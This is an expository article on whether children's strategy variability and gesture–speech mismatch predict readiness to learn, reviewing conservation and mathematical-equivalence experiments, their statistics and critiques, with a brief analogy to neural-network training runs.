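# Heightened variability and gesture–speech mismatch as signs of readiness to learn

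## How readiness to learn is defined and tested

Readiness to learn is how likely a learner is to improve on a concept once taught it, beyond what the learner's present performance implies. Developmental psychologists have looked for outward signs of it since at least the 1960s, partly because such signs could help teachers know when to step in. Two proposed signs are forms of inconsistency. One is strategy variability, where a child solves problems of the same kind in several different ways. The other is gesture–speech mismatch, where a child explaining an answer conveys one strategy in speech and another in gesture.

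Imagine two nine-year-olds who each attempt six problems like 5 + 6 + 7 = _ + 7, where the right answer is 11. The first child adds all the numbers in every problem, which here gives 25. The second does the same on three problems, adds only the numbers before the equal sign on two (which here would give 18), and copies a number already on the page on the last. These children are invented, but *Assessing knowledge conveyed in gesture* (Alibali, Flevares and Goldin-Meadow, 1997) describes fourth-graders who got 25 and 18 in these ways. Both children score zero out of six. Is the second one closer to understanding equations, and could anyone know that before teaching them both?

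### The two tasks

Much of the research on this question uses one of two tasks. The first tests conservation, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its shape or arrangement changes. The standard conservation tests go back to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. An experimenter pours water from a tall glass into a low, wide dish and asks whether the amount is still the same. Children between five and eight often say no. One child described in *Transitions in Concept Acquisition* (Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church, 1993) said the dish had less water because it was short and the glass was tall. A child who understands conservation says the amount has not changed and can give a reason, such as that you could pour the water back.

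Mathematical equivalence is the understanding that the two sides of an equation stand for the same quantity. Children typically need explicit teaching to master it, but not to master conservation. In the usual experiment, a child of nine or ten solves six problems of the form 5 + 3 + 4 = _ + 4 and explains each answer. The task is convenient for studying readiness because even if a child gets every problem wrong, the explanations can reveal how many incorrect strategies the child has.

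Many experiments test children once before a lesson and once after. In a microgenetic study, researchers instead observe each child frequently throughout the period of change and analyse the observations trial by trial, as Siegler and Crowley (1991) explain in *The microgenetic method*.

### Why later learning cannot define readiness

The obvious definition of a ready child is one who learns when taught. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues point out that this makes readiness easy to identify, but only in retrospect. Children who benefit from teaching were ready by definition, but the definition can't predict which children will benefit.

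Improvement after instruction is a good standard for judging other definitions of readiness. A researcher can record a proposed sign, teach all the children, and see whether those who showed the sign improved more than those who did not. Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow (1992), in *Is Gesture-Speech Mismatch A General Index of Transitional Knowledge?*, apply this standard strictly. Another research group had classed as transitional a teenager who succeeded on a task before training and failed it afterwards. Perry's group would not have, since the teenager had changed but had shown no readiness to learn.

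The psychologist Charles Brainerd had raised a related objection to Piaget's stages in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* (1978). Children differ in how much they learn from conservation training. Piaget's colleagues in Geneva attributed this to stage, and said that those who learned a moderate amount were in transition between two stages. Brainerd replied that such explanations are circular unless someone can measure the cause of the stage separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. He compared them to telling a mother that her one-year-old sucks his thumb because he is in the oral stage, which tells her only that he sucks his thumb. He contrasted this with a stage theory of movement in salamander embryos, where "the flexure stage" refers to events in the nervous system that a biologist can measure without watching the embryo flex.

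A sign of readiness has to meet fewer requirements than a developmental stage, because it doesn't have to explain learning. A gesture–speech mismatch could predict learning without causing it. But the sign must appear before the learning, and researchers must record it separately. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because the learning itself becomes the evidence that the child was ready.

### Brainerd's criticism of the training studies

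In 1977 Brainerd examined experiments that seemed to show that some children were readier to learn than others. These usually began with a conservation pretest. Researchers classed children who passed some of the problems as transitional and children who passed none as nonconservers, then trained both groups. More of the transitional children reached conservation afterwards, and the researchers concluded that these children had been especially ready to learn.

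According to Goldin-Meadow and colleagues, the flaw is that the transitional children already knew more before training. Suppose the test has four problems and a child must pass three to count as a conserver. One child goes from two correct to three, and another from none to one. Only the first now counts as a conserver, though both improved by one problem. Brainerd reanalysed a large number of conservation studies by subtracting each child's pretest score from the posttest score. He found that the transitional children, who had started with higher scores, made no more progress than the nonconservers.

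Researchers must therefore measure learning as improvement rather than as the level a child finally reaches. They must also use one measure to identify which children are ready and a different one to assess what each child learned.

The second requirement matters even when the first is met, because pretest scores can be correlated with posttest scores or gains for reasons unrelated to readiness. Suppose the training does nothing, and scores vary randomly between the pretest (x) and the posttest (y), with the same overall spread on both. Children who score high on x will still tend to score high on y, so x will appear to predict success if only final levels are considered. Using the gain, y − x, does not remove the problem. The covariance of x with the gain equals the covariance of x with y, minus the variance of x, and this is negative whenever the two tests are imperfectly correlated. Children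 who started higher will therefore seem to learn less.

This also limits what Brainerd's own reanalysis can establish. Difference scores somewhat understate learning in children who start partly correct, because lucky guesses on the pretest tend not to recur and a child who gets three of four problems right can improve by only one. His result shows that the old studies had not demonstrated greater readiness in these children, but it is weaker evidence that the children were no readier.

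Whether partly correct children seem readier to learn can depend on how improvement is scored. *Task orders and stages of development in conservation training* (Norton, 1980), a thesis on 126 kindergarten and first-grade children, used training in which children laid matchsticks into a straight path to match a model of a different shape. Children who had been partly correct at the start did much better than the others when Norton counted how many improved, but the difference disappeared when she compared the average size of the gains. Some partly correct children also improved in the control groups, which took the tests again without any training. Without these groups, improvement from practice with the tests could have been mistaken for readiness to learn from the training.

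To rule out present performance as an explanation for differences in learning, researchers can admit only children who fail every pretest problem. Every child then starts at zero, so the posttest score equals the gain. The 1988 equivalence experiment by Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow did this. Some of the children benefited from the lesson and others did not, so a child can be ready to learn without solving any pretest problems correctly.

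Partial success on a test is not sufficient to show readiness either, and Goldin-Meadow and colleagues cite work by Robert Siegler and Alexander Wilkinson on this point. Siegler asked children which side of a balance scale would go down. Many five-year-olds and eight-year-olds used the same rule, that the side with more weight always sinks, which works when the weights are equally far from the middle. But the eight-year-olds were much more likely to learn a better rule when taught. Wilkinson gave children the same set of problems twice. Some who were partly correct failed the same problems both times, which suggests they consistently applied one faulty rule, while others failed a different set each time. A single test score cannot distinguish these two groups. Wilkinson did not then train the children, so his study does not show whether the inconsistent ones would have learned more.

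A test of readiness also depends on which lesson the children receive. Perry and colleagues compared training in a procedure for solving equivalence problems with training in the principle behind them. Gesture–speech mismatch predicted which children would progress after training in the principle, but not after training in the procedure. They argue that this is to be expected, because a child can learn a procedure by rote. That is reasonable, but if researchers can decide after the fact that a lesson was the wrong sort, they can explain away any failure of the sign to predict learning. They therefore need to choose the lesson and the posttest in advance.

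### Three claims that are easy to run together

Alibali and colleagues write that, across a variety of theories, "periods of conceptual transition are characterized by variability", and in the next sentence they infer that variability is associated with readiness to learn. There are three related but separate claims here, and each needs its own evidence.

- **Variability is high during change.** This is the easiest to support and the least surprising. Any child who replaces one strategy with another gradually will use both for a while. Someone who observes this has learned that change is under way, which the child's rising score might have revealed anyway.
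- **Variability rises before change.** Here the order of events matters. The researcher needs repeated observations of the same learner, including a stretch when the learner was still consistent, and has to show that the rise began before performance improved.
- **Variability predicts who will learn.** This requires a comparison between learners, with variability measured before the lesson and improvement measured after it.

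Variability could predict which children learn without rising before a change, if some children are always more variable than others, on every subject, and also learn faster. Variability could also rise in nearly every child at some point, with some then reaching the right answer and others returning to a wrong one. In that case, a teacher could not use the rise to tell which children would learn.

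A sign of readiness is useful to the extent that researchers can measure it before the change and it predicts the change better than current performance does. High variability during a change meets neither condition.

### Putting a number on variability

When answers are either right or wrong, variance is the natural measure of variability. Score a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let p be the probability of a correct answer. The average score is p, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from that score, is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², or p(1−p). The variance is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when the learner is always right or always wrong.

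The formula contains only p, so a learner who goes from always wrong to always right must pass through a period of high variance, whatever the underlying learning process. Because accuracy determines the variance, the variance cannot improve a prediction that already takes accuracy into account. It also cannot distinguish between the two children who failed all six equations, because it is zero for both.

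To tell those two children apart, one has to look at their strategies. The usual measure is entropy, which is how unpredictable the next strategy is, in bits. It is calculated by multiplying each strategy's share of the answers by the base-2 logarithm of that share, adding the results and reversing the sign. The second child's answers split 3, 2 and 1, so the shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and the entropy is 0.50 + 0.53 + 0.43, or about 1.46 bits. An even split between three strategies would give the maximum for three, 1.58 bits. The first child used one strategy for all six answers and has an entropy of 0.

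Entropy also has weaknesses. If a child has just two strategies, one always right and one always wrong, entropy is again a function of p alone. Its value changes with how finely the researcher distinguishes strategies. Six answers are also very few. A child who uses a second strategy one time in ten has about a 53 per cent chance of not using it in any of the six, in which case the child would look perfectly consistent.

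### Between learners, over time, and at one moment

Variation can occur between learners, as when two children in the same class solve the same problem differently. It can occur within one learner over time, as when a child uses one strategy on Monday and another on Thursday. It can also occur within one learner at one moment, most clearly when a child's words and gestures don't match in a single explanation. Six problems done in one sitting come close to a single moment, provided the child isn't learning from them.

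None of these can substitute for another. If half a class always adds all the numbers and the other half always stops at the equal sign, the class has an entropy of one bit, but each child has an entropy of zero. Averages mislead in a similar way. If thirty children each switch abruptly but on different days, the class average changes smoothly. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, observes that conventional studies concentrate on group data and treat individual variation as statistical noise. Microgenetic researchers keep each individual's record, and Education for Thinking's *Microgenetic Method* reports that they repeatedly find one person using a range of strategies over time on the same task. Siegler's work on children's addition is a leading example.

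Variation appears in the same three places in artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, over many small steps. A seed is a number that sets the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seeds are roughly comparable to two children given the same lessons. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, and a series of checkpoints from one run shows variation over time. Many answers sampled from a single checkpoint show variation at one moment. They isolate it better than a child's answers can, because the saved weights stay the same however many questions the network answers.

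A training transition is an abrupt change, during training, in what a network can do or in its internal structure. Suppose ten runs with different seeds all go from always failing a task to always succeeding, but at different steps. The variance in success between runs is zero before any run has changed, reaches its maximum of 0.25 when five have changed, and returns to zero when all ten have. This variance can't be used to predict the first transition, because it stays at zero until that transition happens. Predicting it would require some other difference that an observer could detect while all ten runs were still failing.

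## Children whose hands and words disagree

When every child in a group fails every problem, their scores can't show who is about to learn. In the 1980s the psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues found that children who produced many gesture–speech mismatches while explaining wrong answers were more likely than the others to learn from a lesson.

The claim rests on two experiments. In the first, published in 1986, Breckinridge Church and Goldin-Meadow studied conservation in children aged five to eight. In the second, published in 1988, Michelle Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow studied mathematical equivalence in children aged nine and ten. The researchers called children who produced many mismatches discordant and those who produced few or none concordant.

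### How researchers identify a mismatch

Each explanation gets two codes, one for speech and one for gesture. In both experiments, according to Perry and colleagues, coders coded the speech with the picture off and the gestures with the sound off, and compared the two codes only afterwards. Otherwise, a coder who could hear the words might read a vague gesture as agreeing with them.

Coders also need a way to decide what a silent gesture means. The researchers built a dictionary of gestures by noting which gesture a pilot group of children most often made with each spoken explanation. If most children who say they added everything also point at every number, the dictionary entry for that gesture is "add all the numbers".

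Goldin-Meadow and colleagues describe a girl who, in the conservation task with the tall glass and the wide dish, said that "the dish is lower than the glass" while curving her hand into a wide C near the dish and a narrower C near the glass. Her speech is coded as height and her gesture as width, so this is a mismatch. A boy who also talked about height used his palm to mark the heights of the water in the two containers, so his gesture matched his speech. The exact shape of the hand doesn't matter. Goldin-Meadow and Sandhofer (1999) describe another child from the 1986 experiment who talked about height while showing the widths with two upright palms, which was also a mismatch.

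One boy explaining the problem 5 + 3 + 4 = _ + 4, where the right answer is 8, said, "I added 5 plus 3 plus 4." Coders record this as adding the numbers before the equal sign, which gives 12. But he pointed to every number on both sides of the equal sign and then to the blank, which they record as adding all the numbers, giving 16. His explanation was therefore a mismatch. Another child pointed in the same way but said he had added all four numbers, so his explanation was a match.

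The speech and gesture in a mismatch can be compatible. The dish is both lower and wider than the glass, and a child who put those two facts together would have a reason to think that the amount of water had not changed. In *Gestures can help children learn mathematics*, Seccia and Goldin-Meadow (2024) describe a child whose gesture is more advanced than the speech. The child looks at two rows of checkers and says that the spread-out row has more "because you moved them", while pointing to the checkers in pairs, one from each row. The researchers add that children who express one wrong strategy in speech and another wrong strategy in gesture are also ready to learn.

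Garber, Alibali and Goldin-Meadow (1998) report that independent observers tend to give the same gesture the same meaning. A separate group, Stone, Webb and Mahootian, also coded teenagers' gestures reliably with the sound off. Coders find it harder to agree about mismatches, because they must agree on both the speech and the gesture. If two coders agreed on 90 per cent of the speech and 90 per cent of the gestures, and their disagreements were unrelated, they would agree on both for 81 per cent of the explanations. A mistake in either code will also usually turn a true match into an apparent mismatch. Random mistakes would make discordant and concordant children harder to tell apart, and a real link with learning harder to find.

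### The conservation experiment

Church and Goldin-Meadow gave the children a series of conservation tasks and asked them to explain their judgments. The number of mismatches per child ranged from zero to six in six explanations. About 46 per cent of the children were discordant. The children then received instruction in conservation and took a posttest. The discordant children were more likely to have benefited from the instruction.

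Brainerd's two requirements were to score improvement instead of final level, and to measure readiness and learning separately. Church and Goldin-Meadow counted a child as having benefited only if the child gave a reason for conservation on the posttest that he or she had not given on the pretest. A child who had already said that you could pour the water back would get no credit for saying so again.

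This satisfies the first requirement but only partly satisfies the second. The researchers compared spoken explanations with gestures to identify mismatches, then used spoken explanations again to measure learning. The two measures are therefore not fully independent, as Goldin-Meadow and colleagues acknowledge in a note.

Church addressed the problem in 1987 by reanalysing the results using the children's judgments, their answers about whether the amount was still the same. She counted how many more judgments each child got right on the posttest and a follow-up test than on the pretest. Children who had produced many mismatches were still significantly more likely to improve and keep the improvement.

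She also checked whether the children's ages, or their correct judgments and spoken reasons for conservation on the pretest, could account for the result. When her analysis included these factors, discordance still helped to predict who would improve, so the result does not seem to arise just because discordant children understood more about conservation at the start.

### The equivalence experiment

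The 1988 experiment is easier to interpret because it meets both of Brainerd's requirements. Every child had failed every pretest problem, so any later success was progress. The researchers also measured readiness separately from learning, identifying discordant children by their explanations and judging learning by the problems the children solved.

The analysis included 37 children, who each solved six problems on the pretest and explained their answers. The researchers classed children as discordant if at least three of their six explanations contained a mismatch. This gave 13 discordant and 24 concordant children. Seven of the concordant children had not gestured at all.

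After a lesson on the principle of equivalence, the children took a posttest with more addition problems and a generalization test with multiplication problems. Perry and colleagues counted only children who succeeded on both tests as successful, because they wanted evidence of more than a memorised procedure. They report that 8 of the 13 discordant children (0.62) and 6 of the 24 concordant children (0.25) were successful.

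The difference is 37 percentage points. Eight discordant children succeeded and five did not, so their odds of success were 8/5, or 1.6. Among concordant children the odds were 6/18, or about 0.33. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.8.

That is a large effect, but 37 children are too few to estimate it precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.1 to about 20, so the data are compatible with anything from a very weak relationship to an extremely strong one. The researchers' test gave p = .03, which means that if mismatch were unrelated to learning, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. If one of the eight successful discordant children had failed, the same test would have given p = .08, above the usual threshold of .05.

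Discordant children were more likely to succeed, but mismatch is not a reliable way to predict which individual children will learn. Fourteen of the 37 children succeeded, so predicting that nobody would learn would have been right for 23 of them, or 62 per cent. Predicting success for the discordant children and failure for the rest would have been right for 26, or 70 per cent. A teacher who taught only the discordant children would have passed over six of the 14 who were ready to learn.

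The researchers also considered whether discordant children might simply have been older or better at mathematics. They used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how well several variables together account for an outcome. They included age, school grade, mathematical level and discordance, then removed each in turn. Only removing discordance made the regression significantly worse at accounting for success.

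This is good evidence that mismatch carried information the other three variables did not. It is weaker evidence that age was irrelevant, because age and grade overlap so much that removing either one might make little difference even if being older helped. The four variables also leave out the number of different strategies a child mentioned in speech. Children might produce mismatches because they know many strategies, in which case counting the strategies might predict learning just as well.

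### A sign about one concept

Perhaps some children gesture loosely or unusually whatever they are talking about. If those children also happened to learn faster, mismatch would predict learning without reflecting their understanding of equations or conservation.

Goldin-Meadow and colleagues report that children in the 1988 research tended to produce mismatches on equivalence, which they were still learning, but not on conservation, which children of nine and ten have usually mastered. Mismatches therefore depend on the task rather than being a fixed habit of the child. However, *Integrating Embodied Cognition and Information Processing*, a review of this work, describes conservation as the conceptually easier task, so some children might produce mismatches whenever a problem is difficult for them, whether or not they are about to understand it.

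Later work by Goldin-Meadow's group makes this less likely, though it doesn't rule it out. They found that a child could be discordant on one mathematical concept and concordant on another. Children's patterns also changed as they learned, which a lifelong habit of gesturing loosely wouldn't explain. After the lesson in the 1988 experiment, about a third of the discordant children became concordant with a correct understanding of equivalence. In a 1990 training study, Wagner, Scott, Church and Goldin-Meadow followed children's explanations throughout the lessons. The children began with matching but incorrect explanations, went through a period of mismatches, and ended with matching and correct ones.

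The period of mismatches does not always end in understanding. In 1990 Church reported on children she had followed for several months without training them in conservation. Many went from expressing two ideas per problem back to expressing one, which was still wrong. Mismatch can still be a sign of readiness, because readiness concerns what happens when a child is taught. But an observer who sees many mismatches can't assume that the child will soon master the concept unaided.

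### A failure with fifteen-year-olds, and the reply

The most direct early challenge to the idea that mismatch indicates readiness came from Stone, Webb and Mahootian in 1991. They studied fifteen-year-olds trying to find out why some rods bend more than others. To test one factor properly, you have to compare two rods that differ only in that factor. Some of the teenagers could already do this, some could do it only after a training activity, and others could not do it even then. If mismatch indicates readiness, the teenagers who learned from the activity should have produced the most mismatches beforehand, but they did not.

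Perry and colleagues replied in 1992, asking whether mismatch is a general sign of transition. They argued that Stone's group had scored mismatches differently from the 1988 experiment, in which explanations without gesture still counted towards a child's total. Stone's group left these out, along with explanations whose gestures conveyed no information about the task, such as beating time with the hand.

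The choice of rule can change which group a child belongs to. Suppose a child's six explanations include two mismatches, one match and three with speech alone. Under the original rule, two out of six (33 per cent) are mismatches, so the child is concordant. Under Stone's rule, two out of three (67 per cent) are mismatches, so the child is discordant.

When Perry's group applied Stone's rule to their own 1988 data, the relationship with learning was no longer significant. The table shows both results, along with a calculation from the published figures that uses the original rule but excludes the seven children who never gestured.

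| Grouping of the 1988 children | Discordant children who succeeded | Concordant children who succeeded | Difference | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, all 37 children | 8 of 13 (62%) | 6 of 24 (25%) | 37 points | 4.8 | .03 |
| Original rule, only the 30 who gestured | 8 of 13 (62%) | 6 of 17 (35%) | 26 points | 2.9 | .15 |
| Stone's rule, only the 30 who gestured | 9 of 17 (53%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | 14 points | 1.8 | .43 |

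Fourteen children succeeded under either rule, and Stone's rule includes only children who gestured, so none of the seven children who didn't gesture succeeded. Part of the original effect therefore comes from a simpler difference between children who gestured while explaining and children who didn't. Among those who gestured, the discordant children still did better, but the gap is smaller, and 30 children are too few to show that it is real.

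Perry's group counted explanations without gesture for a theoretical reason. They believe that a child in transition has two ideas active at once, so an explanation in speech alone, which expresses only one idea, should count as evidence against transition. They had also published results using this rule three years before Stone's study, so they can't have adopted it to win the argument. Still, a child with a second idea may not gesture about it. The reanalysis was meant to show why Stone's group found nothing, but it also shows how much the 1988 result depends on this scoring rule.

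A different scoring rule would not fully explain Stone's result. The teenagers who already knew how to test the rods had gestured less than the others, so counting explanations without gesture would lower their rate of mismatches. But the comparison that matters for readiness is between the teenagers who learned and those who failed to learn. These two groups had given about the same number of explanations without informative gestures, and Perry's group concede that rescoring would probably not separate them. Among the teenagers who couldn't do the task at first, 53 per cent of the discordant ones later succeeded, compared with 44 per cent of the concordant ones, a difference that was not significant.

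Perry's group therefore placed more weight on the training. In Stone's activity, the teenagers decided which of two pairs of rods gave the better test, and Perry's group saw no evidence that this taught them a general understanding of how to isolate one factor. They had already found that discordant and concordant children did not differ on equivalence after training in a procedure. The objection is plausible, but nobody had shown that discordant teenagers would learn more from a better lesson. Perry's group acknowledged that the prediction might fail even with better training, in which case researchers would have to ask why mismatch reflects transition for some concepts and not for others.

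They also objected that one of Stone's comparisons combined two very different kinds of concordant teenager. Some made gestures that matched their speech because they had mastered the task, and others because they were settled on a wrong approach. This criticism is sound. The 1988 experiment avoided the problem by including only children who had failed the pretest.

### Evidence from outside the group

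Goldin-Meadow and Church co-authored both founding studies, and much of the early work that followed came from the same group. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists the 1986 paper and several of the group's papers from the 1990s under a single grant. The shared methods make the experiments easy to compare, but any weakness in those methods could affect all of them.

Perry and colleagues cited a 1991 conference poster by Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith to show that the finding was not confined to their own laboratory. The poster described children between 16 and 22 months old during the naming explosion, when toddlers rapidly start using many new words. The children made a relatively large number of errors such as pointing at a cow while saying "dog", even though they already used "dog" reliably. These errors are evidence that speech and gesture can disagree during rapid learning. But the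 children's vocabularies were already growing quickly when the errors happened, so they don't show that mismatches come first or predict which children will learn. A toddler who calls a cow a dog may also have just picked the wrong word, which is different from having two ideas about how to solve a problem.

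## What a mismatch reveals and whether gesturing helps cause learning

In 1993 Goldin-Meadow and colleagues argued that a child who is close to learning a concept, or in a transitional state, has two ideas about the same problem active at once, and can express one in speech and the other in gesture. If so, the two competing ideas that define the transitional state also produce the mismatch between speech and gesture.

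### How two ideas could produce a mismatch

The model starts from a difference between what a child can say and what a child can show in gesture. For example, a child might have three strategies for the problem 4 + 3 + 9 = _ + 9. The child can both say and gesture "add all the numbers" and "add the numbers before the equal sign". The third strategy, adding only the 4 and the 3, is correct, but the child can express it only by pointing to those two numbers.

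When an adult asks for an explanation, the child picks one of the three strategies at random. If the child can both say and gesture that strategy, the explanation is a match. If the child picks the correct strategy, which they can gesture but not say, they put a different strategy into words and the explanation is a mismatch. This child should produce matches two-thirds of the time, or in four explanations out of six.

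On this account, a child begins with wrong strategies that they can express in both speech and gesture, then acquires correct strategies that come out only in gesture, and later finds words for them. Teaching should help most in the middle period.

Goldin-Meadow and colleagues suggest that ideas can appear in gesture before speech because a gesture can convey an image whole, while speech requires the child to break it into parts. For example, a child who can't describe how the two sides of an equation are related can still convey that they have equal status by sweeping a flat palm under one side and then the other. Conservation and equivalence both involve some spatial reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge that ideas might appear in speech first on other subjects, such as moral reasoning. They also restrict the model to learning in which one strategy replaces another. A child who builds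 steadily on existing knowledge, or who only gets faster with practice, might never have two competing ideas.

### How mismatches come and go during a lesson

Alibali and Goldin-Meadow (1993) looked for this sequence in a training study that taught fourth-graders mathematical equivalence. They compared speech with gesture in each explanation the children gave from the pretest through the training. According to Goldin-Meadow and Alibali (2013), in *Gesture's Role in Speaking, Learning, and Creating Language*, a large majority of the children who gestured followed all or part of the path from wrong explanations in which gesture matched speech, to mismatches, to correct explanations in which the two matched.

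The "all or part" standard is easy to meet, because a child who went from consistent wrong explanations to mismatches and stopped there would fit the path without having learned to solve anything. The clearest exception would be a child who went straight from consistently wrong to consistently right explanations, and the large majority did not do that.

The study followed individual children, so the order of events is not an artefact of averaging across a class. It supports the claim that variability rises before a child settles on the right strategy. However, some of the observations come from the lesson itself, so the teaching may have caused some of the mismatches. Those mismatches would still be a real stage in learning, but a teacher couldn't use them to decide whom to teach, because the lesson would already have started.

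### Strategies that appear only in gesture

If the model is correct, discordant children should have more strategies that they express in gesture but never in speech. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues checked this with the pretests of 58 children from the training study, leaving out five who had not gestured. Across each child's six explanations, they counted the strategies that appeared only in gesture, only in speech, or at some point in both.

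| Average number of strategies per child | 35 discordant children | 23 concordant children |
|---|---|---|
| Only in gesture | 1.77 | 0.52 |
| Only in speech | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| In both | 1.20 | 1.48 |
| Total | 3.37 | 2.09 |

The difference between discordant and concordant children was statistically significant for only one of the three types of strategy, those found in gesture alone (the first row). Discordant children could express about as many strategies in speech as concordant children, but they expressed more in gesture.

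Some of this difference follows from the definition of discordance. If a child gestures a strategy but never says it, any explanation containing that gesture is a mismatch. A child with three such strategies must produce at least three mismatches, which is enough to count as discordant. Concordant children were therefore bound to have few gesture-only strategies.

A child could produce a mismatch on every problem without having any gesture-only strategies, for example by saying "add all" while gesturing "add to the equal sign" on one problem, then swapping the two on the next. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues also calculated how many children would have been discordant if each single-modality strategy had produced just one mismatch. They got 9 of the 58, far fewer than the 35 they observed, so the minimum number of mismatches that the definition guarantees can't account for the groups.

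The definition also treats speech and gesture alike, so it doesn't explain why discordant children expressed more than four times as many strategies only in gesture as only in speech. That imbalance is better evidence for the model than the gap between 1.77 and 0.52.

Coding errors could create a similar imbalance, because a pointing hand is easier to misread than a spoken sentence, and a misread gesture can look like a strategy the child never mentions. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues report a small study with Philip Garber in which children who had failed every problem rated the acceptability of answers produced by six different strategies, from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely"). Nine of the children had shown some strategies only in gesture. They gave answers from those strategies an average of 2.01, compared with 1.41 for strategies they had never produced and 3.09 for strategies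 they had both said and gestured. If the gesture codes were mostly noise, the first two averages should have been about the same. Still, a score of 2 means "maybe not", so these children were at most weakly inclined to accept the strategies they had only gestured.

The researchers also predicted how many matches each child would produce by dividing the number of strategies the child used in both speech and gesture by the total number in the child's repertoire. This gave 20 concordant and 38 discordant children, close to the actual 23 and 35. In a rival model, the child picks a strategy for speech and a strategy for gesture independently, and matches only by chance. The child with two sayable strategies and one gesture-only strategy would then match on each sayable strategy with probability 1/2 × 1/3, for a total of one-third. This model predicted 10 concordant and 48 discordant children,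 which differed significantly from the actual counts.

This comparison favours a single shared set of strategies over two separate ones, but the good fit is weaker evidence than it looks because the repertoires and the matches come from the same six explanations. If speech and gesture match in all six, the child necessarily has no single-modality strategies, so the formula has to predict six matches. A stronger test would estimate the repertoire from one set of problems and predict mismatches on another.

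In 1999, Church compared three predictors of learning from a conservation lesson: the number of mismatches, the number of explanations with two strategies in speech, and the total number of strategies in speech. Each predicted learning on its own, but Goldin-Meadow and Alibali report that only mismatch remained a significant predictor when Church included all three. This partly answers the worry that mismatch merely reflects a large spoken repertoire. But discordant children's extra strategies are mostly in gesture, and none of Church's three predictors was the total across speech and gesture. That total might have predicted learning as well as mismatch did.

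### The cost of holding two ideas

A mismatch in an explanation doesn't prove that the child had two ideas while solving the problem. The child might have used one strategy to get the answer and thought of another when an adult asked about it.

Goldin-Meadow, Nusbaum, Garber and Church tested whether discordant children, whose gestures and speech often mismatch, have two ideas active at once. They asked children to solve equivalence problems while remembering a list of words, reasoning that two active ideas would take more mental effort than one and leave less for the words. Discordant and concordant children both solved almost none of the problems, but the discordant children recalled fewer words, which suggests that they were working harder on the problems.

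A generally poor memory among the discordant children would not explain their extra effort, which Goldin-Meadow and colleagues describe as appearing only on the problems the children had explained with mismatches. But the experiment measures effort rather than the number of ideas. A child who is unsure about one strategy, or who checks it repeatedly, might also forget more words.

The effort of holding two ideas would make the transitional state hard to sustain. A child could leave it by settling on the right idea or by going back to the old one. This is how Goldin-Meadow and colleagues interpret the untaught children in Church's 1990 research who returned to a single wrong idea. Some of these returns would happen by chance, because a child who happens to produce many mismatches in one session will tend to produce fewer in the next. But if the pattern is real, frequent mismatches show that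 a child's understanding is unstable, not whether it will improve or regress.

The content of the gestures might indicate the direction in which a child's understanding is changing, even if the number of mismatches doesn't. Of the 58 children in the equivalence analysis, 34 expressed at least one correct strategy before the lesson, 26 of them only in gesture and eight in both gesture and speech. None expressed one only in speech. In the 1986 conservation experiment, most of the children who first gave a spoken reason for conservation on the posttest had already gestured that reason on the pretest.

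That last finding is about how many of the children who learned had first gestured a correct reason. A teacher needs to know how many of the children who gesture a correct reason will go on to learn, which could be few even if nearly all the learners had gestured one first.

### Whether adults notice and respond

Mismatch could be a by-product of a child's thinking, with no effect on what the child learns. But it could affect learning if adults notice an idea that the child gestures but doesn't say, and teach the child differently.

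Alibali and colleagues showed 20 teachers and 20 undergraduates short videos of 12 children explaining wrong answers to equations. Six children expressed the same strategy in speech and gesture, and six expressed different ones. Both groups of adults often described strategies that the child had not put into speech, and many of these could have come only from watching the child's hands or from guessing.

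Goldin-Meadow and Alibali report that teachers mentioned a strategy more often when a child had only gestured it than when the child had not expressed it at all. The researchers made this comparison to test whether teachers were picking up strategies from the children's gestures or guessing them. In one video, a boy said he had added all the numbers on the left of 5 + 6 + 7 = _ + 7 but pointed to just the 5 and the 6. One teacher remarked that once he saw the connection between the two 7s, it should be clear that "the 5 and 6 belong in the box".

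Teachers were no better at this than undergraduates. Adults also seem better at noticing the idea than at judging readiness. In pilot work for the same study, Alibali and colleagues asked adults to rate how ready each child was to learn. The ratings were unrelated to the readiness suggested by the child's speech and gestures, so the researchers asked for descriptions instead.

Videos give adults more time to watch than a classroom does, and the adults in this study saw each video twice. But Goldin-Meadow and Sandhofer found that listeners could also pick up gestured information from a speaker in the room. However, a gesture that conveyed something different from the speech could make listeners less likely to take in what the speaker had said.

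Noticing an idea in a child's gestures matters only if it changes the teaching. In 1992 Church and others asked untrained adults to teach conservation to children one at a time. The adults put more emphasis on the principles behind conservation when they taught children who produced mismatches. In 2003 Goldin-Meadow and Singer found that teachers giving individual lessons on equations offered a wider range of strategies to children who produced mismatches.

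If adults unknowingly give discordant children a richer lesson than concordant children, the discordant children could learn more even if both groups were equally ready. Mismatch would then look like a sign of readiness, although the difference came from the teaching. Researchers can prevent this by giving every child the same scripted lesson.

In 2005, Singer and Goldin-Meadow studied how such teaching affects children. According to Scientific American's *Hands in the Air*, children learn better when teachers adjust instruction to their gestures. But to show that the adjustment itself helps, a researcher would have to give the same lesson to children whose gestures match their speech and find that it helped them less. Otherwise, the lesson might be better for everyone because it includes more strategies.

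Related evidence comes from much younger children. According to Goldin-Meadow and Alibali, when mothers put a toddler's gestures into words, the child tends to learn those words sooner than words for gestures the mothers don't translate. This fits the idea that children's gestures prompt useful teaching, though mothers may also be more likely to translate gestures for words the child was about to learn anyway.

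### Making children gesture

Gesturing could also directly help the child learn. To test this, researchers need to decide which children gesture, because children who gesture spontaneously may differ from the others in many ways.

In 2007 Broaders, Cook, Mitchell and Goldin-Meadow told some children who couldn't solve equivalence problems to move their hands while explaining their answers, and told others not to. The children who gestured often added new, correct strategies that they expressed only with their hands, though their answers were still wrong. The Psychologist reports that after a later lesson, these children solved an average of 1.5 more problems than the children told not to gesture.

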